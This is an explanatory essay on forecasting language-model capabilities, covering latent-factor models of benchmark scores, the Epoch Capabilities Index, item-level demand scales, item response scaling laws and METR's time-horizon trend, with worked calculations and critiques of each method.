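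A dated prediction also doesn't address Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's concern about measurement, because a forecast of an MMLU score can come true without showing what MMLU measures. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which gives psychologists a reason to think the tests measure something in common. Commentators have given language models IQs of 100 and 150, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that these scores lack the correlations that make an IQ meaningful in people.

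### When only the exact answer counts

Exact success is the right measure for some tasks, even though its curve is harder to extrapolate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails or goes to the wrong person. Similarly, a safety assessor who asks whether a model can carry out a ten-step attack may need to know how often it completes all ten steps. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their argument as a point about predictability, not as advice to avoid sharp metrics.

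The forecaster can use a smooth metric to predict a sharp one. If she expects the next model to get 97 per cent of tokens right, p^10 gives an exact success rate of 74 per cent. If her forecast is off by one percentage point, that becomes 66 or 82 per cent. The conversion assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. If a model gets 90 per cent of the answers completely right and every token wrong in the rest, its per-token accuracy and exact success rate are both 90 per cent, but p^10 gives 35 per cent. She would need to check how errors cluster in existing models before relying on the formula.

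Changing the metric changes the shape of the performance curve and how early a forecaster can predict an improvement, but not the model's outputs. When Schaeffer's group switched to token edit distance, GPT-3's improvement at addition looked steady instead of sudden, although its incorrect sums remained incorrect.

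## A few factors behind many benchmark scores

Developers now often report scores on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and those scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model that does well on hard science questions usually does well at programming too. If a few underlying quantities account for most of the differences between models, a forecaster can estimate them from a handful of tests and predict scores on the rest. Statisticians call these quantities latent factors because they infer them from how scores vary together.

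### Filling the gaps in a table of scores

Suppose four models have taken some or all of four benchmarks. The scores here are invented percentages.

| Model | Competition maths | Science questions | Programming | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 75 | ? | 55 | ? |

Each row is model A's row plus some amount of each of two patterns. The first pattern, (10, 5, 10, 5), raises every score, as general ability would. The second, (5, 0, −5, −5), raises maths and lowers programming and long documents. Model B has 2 units of the first and 1 of the second, while C has 2 and −1. Subtracting A's scores from every row leaves a table of rank two, which means that two numbers determine each model's row.

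Model D scores 35 points more than A in maths and 25 more in programming. If g and h are its amounts of the two patterns, then

10g + 5h = 35 and 10g − 5h = 25

so g is 3 and h is 1. The predicted scores are 65 on science questions and 55 on long documents.

Real scores fit such patterns only roughly, and nobody knows the patterns beforehand. A program can start with random patterns, find the amount of each that best fits the known scores, use those amounts to improve the patterns, and repeat until neither changes much. Film services can use the same method to guess how a viewer would rate a film she hasn't seen.

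### Two factors in 2,604 scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, or about 31 per model. The scores came from developers and outside testers, who often used different harnesses.

The researchers first converted percentages to log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)), where s is the score. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as much as a rise from 90 to about 93. They then hid some of each model's scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points. Guessing the benchmark's average score gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for the model's overall strength reduced it to about 8.

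The claim is that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. The chosen predictor, BenchPress, uses three for each model, an average level and two factors. A method that used strictly two had a median error of 5.1 points, so the claim is only slightly overstated.

The main evidence for two factors is that using two predicted hidden scores with the least error. Two factors also explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps, but those blocks were small, such as 13 benchmarks and six models. The prediction test is also limited, because the best number of factors for prediction depends on the amount of data. With only 31 scores per model, a real third factor might be too hard to estimate to improve predictions.

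In their most informative test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they fitted the predictor only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The 27 models came out after DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and up to GPT-5.1 (November 2025), a period they chose before looking at the errors. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

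This is the paper's strongest evidence of transfer over time, because patterns that described only the older models would not have helped with newer ones. However, the figures understate the method's error because they count every revealed score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 30 scores, revealing five puts the median of all 30 errors at about the tenth smallest of the 25 actual prediction errors. Revealing ten puts it at about the fifth smallest of 20. Some of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting more revealed scores as zero errors. The method also requires several benchmark results from the finished model, so it can't forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

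BenchPress was more accurate than guessing each benchmark's median on two other collections of scores. On HELM, a public leaderboard, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing the median. On Every Eval Ever, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0. On an August 2026 update of the original table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points. BenchPress still used two factors there, so that result doesn't show whether a third has become useful.

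Prediction errors varied about fortyfold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were less accurate for weaker models, models that answer directly instead of reasoning at length first, and models with few known scores or no close match in the table. Scores were harder to predict on benchmarks with few results, widely spread scores or no closely correlated benchmark. Predictions for the newest third of the models were less accurate when based on the oldest third than on the middle third, so the patterns become less reliable over time.

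Researchers can partly tell in advance which predictions to trust by checking how much relevant data there is and whether several prediction methods agree. The most trusted fifth of predictions had a median error of 1.8 points.

### Earlier factor studies

Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), reviews three earlier attempts to explain benchmark scores with a few factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, though the sample was small.

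Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models to try to group tests according to a theory of human cognitive abilities, but the scores did not divide that way. A statistical model with two factors did fit, with a general factor affecting every test and a second covering reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation according to Kearns, but 85 per cent according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Kearns also reports that its average loading, the strength of its link to a test, was 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation explained, and 0.81 squared is 0.656, which supports the lower figure.

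Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used factors for forecasting. Their "observational scaling laws" use models that developers have already published, 77 in this case, instead of a series trained for the purpose. They reduced each model's scores on seven benchmarks to three numbers, of which the first accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. Within a family of models, which share a design and training method but differ in size, each number follows

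s = t·log C + v

where C is training compute and the constants t and v differ between families. A logistic curve shared by all families then converts the three numbers into a score on another task. Because the curve is shared, researchers can fit it to many developers' models at once. With curves fitted to weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted stronger models' scores better than compute or parameter count did, even on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

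### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster interested mainly in the general factor can put every model on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness k, chosen so that the model's expected score is close to

1/(1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

This resembles item response theory, the statistical method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. If k is 0.1, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty should score 27 per cent, and a model 5 points above it should score 62 per cent.

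On Epoch AI's figures, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5). Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, lists a score of 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Adding 13 months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's score gives about 166, very close to Astra's score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

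The index's steady rise partly depends on how its scale is defined. On a given benchmark, each additional point raises the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. Another formula linking capability to scores could fit similarly well but turn the straight trend into a curve. The index also does not show what a model is particularly good at. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of the index's data by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham (2025), which found developer-specific differences that general capability did not explain.

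### Ability, size or preparation

The general factor might reflect ability, or it might largely reflect model size, since larger models tend to score higher on everything. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor.

Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Model size therefore explains only part of the correlation. Some of the rest could still be due to scale, since parameter count doesn't reflect how much text a model trained on.

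He then built a "structured capabilities model", which links size, capabilities and scores in two steps:

- Each capability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder.
- Each score, after a logistic transformation that allows for guessing, depends on the capabilities, plus an error specific to that test.

Standard factor analysis leaves out the first step. Ruan's method has no separate error term for each test, so a benchmark's quirks, such as an awkward answer format, can end up in the estimated capabilities.

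In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size. But a version with the logistic transformation and without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent. The transformation, which removes the assumption that scores are linear in the factors, evidently broke up the dominant factor. The largest factors in the structured model also still correlated with size.

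Kearns also compared how well the methods predicted unseen tests. He estimated capabilities from 18 subtasks, then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the remaining subtask to learn how its scores related to those capabilities. From this he predicted the top 20 per cent. He repeated this for all 19 subtasks. The errors below are mean squared errors on the transformed scale, so lower is better.

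| Method | Average error | Error on Temporal Sequences | Average error on the other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 5.88 | 0.89 |
| Ruan's method | 1.47 | 10.09 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 25.29 | 2.35 |

Both factor methods did much better than parameter count. The structured model beat Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one of them, Temporal Sequences, a puzzle about the order of events, accounted for about 70 per cent of its average advantage. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test was unpaired, although both methods were evaluated on the same subtasks, but a paired test on his published errors still gives a p-value of about 0.18. All the subtasks come from one benchmark, so this is a limited test of transfer to new benchmarks.

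Factors might also arise because many developers train their models for the same kinds of test, which would make scores on those tests rise together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work linking their second factor to how much a model was trained on a benchmark's type of task. That factor separates tests of programming and long documents from tests of competition maths and web search. Four of the five models at its programming end come from Anthropic, which would fit a difference in training priorities. However, a model's scores didn't clearly become harder to predict when its developer's other models were removed from the data.

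The first factor is harder to attribute to preparation for particular subjects. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it, and removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference to predictions. But general ability, greater scale and better training for tests of every kind would all produce this pattern. Published scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because developers usually change all three at once.

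### What differs between families

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models how skills grow in different model families, using 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. In this framework, each family has its own starting level for each skill, but all families gain from extra parameters and training text at the same rate. A family that starts ahead of another in maths therefore keeps the same lead when both scale up equally.

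They settled on four skills and tied each to a benchmark they assumed measured only that skill. The table shows how strongly each skill rose with the logarithms of model size and the amount of training text.

| Skill | Benchmark that defines it | Effect of model size | Effect of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
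| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Maths skill depended more on the amount of training text, while common sense depended more on model size. Instruction following depended only weakly on either, probably because models acquire much of it in post-training. Cai and colleagues treated the base and chat versions of the model Yi-1.5 as separate families. The chat version was clearly better at following instructions but similar in the other skills.

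With this method, a forecaster can estimate a family's starting level from its smaller models and then predict a larger model's scores. Cai and colleagues predicted scores this way for larger models from several families, and nearly all observed scores fell within the 95 per cent prediction intervals. The intervals were wide for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, on which scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

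The common rate of improvement is an assumption, which Cai and colleagues suggest relaxing in later work. With fewer than two models per family on average, the data provide little evidence about whether some families gain more from scale than others. If they do, the method's predictions for their largest models will be inaccurate even when its predictions for the smaller ones are right.

### When the population of models changes

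A factor describes differences within a group of models, so it can change when the group does. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus something specific to that test. Across a wide range of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test-specific part might have one of 5. The correlation between the tests is then 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Among the leading models alone, general ability might have a standard deviation of 3. If the test-specific parts still vary as much, the correlation drops to 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26. A researcher would find a strong general factor in the first group and a weak one in the second, even though no model had changed.

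Kearns gives several reasons why the models in these studies poorly represent a stable population. Developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and new models soon replace old ones. Near-copies also matter, because if people submit hundreds of variants of one popular model, its particular strengths count hundreds of times. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591, partly to remove redundant models, whereas Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results.

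The studies also found different numbers of factors, partly because they used different models and tests and partly because they counted factors by different rules.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Comparison with random data |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | Acceptable fit |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 | Best results |
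| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Lowest error on hidden scores |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 | 12 | 4 | Fit, with a penalty for complexity |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Comparison with random data |

This disagreement would be a serious problem if the factors were fixed features of language models. It matters less for prediction, because a forecaster can refit the factors whenever new models come out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos take this approach, describing their two factors as a property of the current set of scores. Their release-date test suggests that such patterns last long enough to help predict scores for the next few models.

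Refitting helps least when a developer releases an unusual model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any model in the table. If a laboratory finds a way to improve programming without improving maths, its first such model won't follow the usual relationship between the two, and a forecaster who tests only its maths will underestimate its programming. The model can be included in later fits, but only after the decision to release it has been made.

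Relying on the predictions could also make them less accurate, an example of Goodhart's law. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked five benchmarks whose scores best predict the rest, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If buyers and regulators looked only at those five, developers could train models to score higher on them without improving the other abilities those scores used to predict. To catch this, evaluators would have to keep running some of the benchmarks the method was meant to let them skip.

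## Predicting success from what a task demands

A benchmark score is an average over many items, the individual questions or tasks in the test. It doesn't show which items a model got right or what made the others hard. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, argue that this is a major reason scaling laws often predict badly and rarely carry over to other tasks. They propose predicting a model's score on each item and then averaging the predictions.

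### What an average can hide

The paper makes this argument with ten invented AI systems of increasing size and 1,000 invented items in two groups. Scores rise with size in both groups, but faster in one. In a test of whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, for example, models might score lower on African-American Vernacular English than on standard English because their training data contained less of it. The table uses made-up percentages that produce the same effect, with half the items in each group.

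| System size | Easier group | Harder group | Average | Straight line through sizes 10 to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 58 | 16 | 37 | 37 |
| 70 | 100 | 28 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 91 |

A forecaster who had seen only the averages up to size 70 would predict 91 per cent at size 100. The true score is 70 per cent, because scores on the easier group have no room left to improve. The average also depends on the mix of items. If four fifths of them came from the harder group, the same system of size 70 would score 42 per cent instead of 64.

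Schellaert and colleagues fitted a curve to the average scores of their seven smallest systems, and trained a small neural network to predict the same systems' scores on each item. Only the network correctly predicted the scores of the three largest systems. The prediction was easy because the researchers gave the network each item's group and capped its predictions at 100 per cent. They call the example exaggerated and idealistic. With a real benchmark, researchers would first have to work out which features of the items matter.

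### Rating each item

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of such features, scored on 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Unguessability, scored separately, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options gets 75 per cent.

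Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

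The ratings can reveal problems with a benchmark before anyone tests a model on it. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but GPT-4o's ratings suggest that it also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks on reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they would reveal little about how a model's performance changes as such problems get harder.

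### Reading an ability from the results

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale. They leave out any item rated higher on another scale, since the other demand might explain a failure. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives its ability profile.

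For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, got 62 per cent of the items selected for knowledge of natural science right, and its ability was 4.3. If an evaluator added 500 copies of every level-5 item, its average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

That result follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the ability would stay the same with different items. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the level-4 science items that need little maths, and 40 per cent of those that also need level-4 maths. The selection rule keeps both kinds. With equal numbers of each, the success rate at level 4 is 60 per cent, but if nine tenths of the items need level-4 maths, it falls to 44 per cent. The problem that Schellaert's group found in averages can therefore recur within a single level.

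Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage to its reasoning model o1. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering were better at logic, maths and picking out relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested this.

### How well the ratings predict success

A profile can explain why a model fails an item. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, rather than using the profiles. They trained it on the 19 numbers for each item and a record of whether the model had solved it. They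 used a separate forest for each model, so the method predicts how an existing model will do on new items, not how a future model will do.

They compared this with a random forest that used embeddings of the words in each question instead of ratings, and with a small Llama model that they trained further to predict success from the question's text.

They tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out of training. The first number in each cell of the table is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives an item the model solved a higher probability of success than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score for every item. The number in brackets is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. All numbers are averages over the 15 models,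 with more weight on those that scored higher.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the Llama predictor at telling successes from failures. They outperform it on unfamiliar tasks, which is good evidence that they capture something general about difficulty. The predicted success rates also stay fairly accurate there, which helps when estimating a model's score on an entire new benchmark.

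The ratings had a much smaller advantage for o1, the strongest model. On new benchmarks, their AUROC for o1 was 0.71, against 0.70 for the Llama predictor. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.83 and 0.74. The ratings also gave AUROCs of about 0.7 for the four smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to gaps in their collection of items, especially a shortage of very hard ones. They expect broader coverage to raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks, but they have not yet shown this.

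These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, according to *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, Microsoft's page about the programme that supported the work. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by some of the researchers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the preprint's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions, and on new tasks it was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama.

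Other papers have since adopted the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rated items in work on measuring AI systems' propensities, or behavioural tendencies. These uses do not replicate the prediction results. A replication would need new items and newer models.

### Question difficulty in scaling laws

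A developer also wants to know how a larger model will do before training it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, bring individual questions into that forecast. They use item response theory, which Epoch AI's index applies in a similar form to whole benchmarks. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability, and z and d are the question's difficulty and steepness. In their data, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

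θ = a·log C + b

The predicted benchmark score is the average of p over the questions. Ability replaces pretraining loss as the middle step between compute and score.

Suppose a test has three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, d is 1 for each, and 100 times the compute raises θ from 0 to 1. The expected score rises from 45 to 63 per cent. If every question were as hard as the hardest one, it would rise from 12 to 27 per cent. One trend in ability thus gives a different curve for each mix of questions, which is what Schellaert's group wanted from a scaling law.

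The main benefit is that a new model needs to answer only a few questions once earlier models' answers have established how difficult each one is. A program chooses the most informative next question based on the answers so far, as in some computerised exams. Truong and colleagues also record the probability a model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than whether it was right. In a simulation, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to estimate question difficulties accurately, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. But the simulation generated these probabilities from the same formula that was being fitted, with errors of only about one percentage point, and real models are unlikely to follow that formula so closely.

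For the main test, they used 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to a billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The benchmarks were ten multiple-choice tests with 37,682 questions in total. They estimated the questions' difficulty from the models trained on five of the mixtures. For the other 20 mixtures, they used 50 questions per benchmark to try to predict from the smaller models which of any two mixtures would give the better billion-parameter model.

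The new method did better than the alternatives on four benchmarks and about as well as the best existing method on three. On the remaining three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions of nearly equal difficulty, which reveal little about differences in ability.

They describe the saving as 99.9 per cent, which compares 50 questions with all 37,682. Asking 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks takes 500 questions, a saving of 98.7 per cent. Neither figure includes the answers used to estimate difficulty, which came from testing models from a fifth of the mixtures on every question. If each mixture had about the same number of checkpoints, the whole experiment would have needed roughly 21 per cent of the answers required for full testing, though later studies could reuse the difficulty estimates.

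Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), a news article about the work, says the method reduces training demands. The paper shows that models have to answer fewer questions, but a developer would still have to train all the small models.

Truong and colleagues also tried the method on repeated attempts at the same question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail all of 50 attempts, so a direct estimate from those 50 would put the chance of success at zero for any k. The method can instead estimate a small p from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. On 12 models and 120 questions, it was usually more accurate than the direct estimate.

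However, Truong and colleagues left out questions with extremely low success rates. These questions determine how fast a benchmark score rises over very large numbers of attempts, so the test provides little evidence about the hardest cases. They call the evidence preliminary.

### Whether the scales are independent of the models

In item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on which models answered it. Truong's group estimated difficulties from the answers of models with at most a billion parameters, all from one project, and other questions might be hard for a different set of models. The group accepts that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not hold under another. It could predict scores on a harder benchmark from results on an easier one, but only because other models had already answered the harder questions, so the method can't be used on a new test.

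Zhou's scales avoid this dependence. The rubrics define the levels in words, and a model's ability is estimated only from its own results, so adding another model doesn't change the other models' scores. The estimates still depend on which items the evaluators collected, as the science and maths example shows. They are also less certain for the best models, which still had a fair chance of success at level 5, so their ability lies beyond the rated range. To fit the curve beyond that range, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero by level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight in the fit. They propose a second rubric to divide the hardest items into levels from 5 to 10 and above.

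The scales also depend on GPT-4o's ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of these ratings with levels that five people had agreed on after discussion. Agreement averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The preprint calls this figure a rank correlation in one place and an index of absolute agreement in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too high.

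GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict in all three tests. This might mean that it rates items as difficult when it finds them difficult itself. The evidence for this is weak, since Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable. Zhou and colleagues reply more generally that the levels have no true values to check against, and that good predictions are a reason to trust the ratings. They expect later models to give better ratings. Each change of rater would require rating the items again and recalculating the old profiles to keep new results comparable with earlier ones.

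### Unfamiliar failures and long tasks

The mental abilities on the list come from research on people and other animals as well as on AI, so the demand levels may not match what is difficult for a language model, which can solve college-level maths problems and still slip on basic arithmetic. If a model's failures had little to do with what people find demanding, its success rate would hardly fall as the rated demand rose. The fitted curves fell steeply for attention and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, so the human-derived levels fit these models' behaviour fairly well for those abilities. The curves were much flatter for knowledge of social science, where an item's level predicted a model's success less well.

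Zhou and colleagues added atypicality partly because models can memorise answers. They added volume because combining many easy steps makes an item harder without making any single step more demanding, as when an answer is marked correct only if all ten of its tokens are right.

Neither method has had a serious test on long tasks with tools. Zhou's group acknowledges that its collection contains few items that require interaction or changing plans, and GPT-4o rates only the text of an item. An agent repairing a program may meet its hardest problem an hour into the work, in a file not mentioned in the instructions. Tools can also remove a demand, as a calculator does for arithmetic, or let the agent find and correct its own mistakes. The same task could therefore be easy with one harness and hard with another, even though its rating would not change.

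Microsoft says researchers can extend the scales to systems that handle images or act in the physical world, but each extension would need new rubrics and tests. Truong's method is hard to apply to long tasks. It relies on the probability of a correct answer, which a model provides directly on multiple-choice questions. For a task that takes an agent hours, an evaluator would have to estimate that probability by running the whole task many times. An easier option is to describe a long task's difficulty with one number, such as the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

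## The time-horizon trend

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

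### From task times to a horizon

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

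Each model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of human time. Suppose the curve for one model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = 4.2 − 0.6 log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side, the log-odds, is zero when p is 50 per cent. That happens when log₂(t) is 7, so the 50 per cent horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance the log-odds must be 1.39, which makes log₂(t) about 4.69 and the 80 per cent horizon about 26 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the model would succeed about 24 per cent of the time.

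The formula is a form of item response theory that uses human time as a proxy for a task's difficulty. It has only two constants for each model, and the 80 per cent horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. Results on long tasks can therefore change that horizon even if the model does no better or worse on 26-minute tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

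### Task length and release date

METR's plot combines two regularities. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizons of the best models grow exponentially with release date. METR estimates each model's horizon from its own results, without using its release date, and then fits a trend through the horizons.

Either regularity could fail without the other. On some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans might have little to do with how hard models find it. A horizon would then mean very little, however fast models were improving. Horizons could also stop growing even if success kept falling predictably with task length in every new model. The growth trend is the more fragile of the two, because it depends on developers continuing to improve their models at the same rate.

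### What the doubling time depends on

In January 2026, METR released a second version of its task suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models and recalculated the trend for different periods. The last column of the table shows how much a horizon would grow in a year at the new suite's rate.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year |
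|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 196-day figure for the new suite uses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

These rates give very different forecasts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. A later model would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, about 2.7 years after Opus 4.5 at the slowest of the three rates, 1.8 years at the middle rate and 1.2 years at the fastest.

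The seven-month doubling time has already been tested once as a forecast, and measured growth was faster than it predicted. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by about 2.4. The gap could partly be noise, because the error on a single model's horizon is roughly a factor of two in each direction, but it fits the shorter doubling times measured since 2024.

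Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper. On the new suite, the horizons of two earlier models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those of two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rose by 55 and 11 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old suite's 95 per cent confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval shows how much the estimate might vary if METR replaced every task, and the two suites share many tasks. A 34-day change after a partial replacement is therefore more noteworthy than the interval suggests.

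METR changed its harness at the same time, but that mattered less. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, did significantly better with the old harness on the old tasks. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both harnesses, and each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes between them.

### How the fit changes a horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. The horizons in the January release predate the correction.

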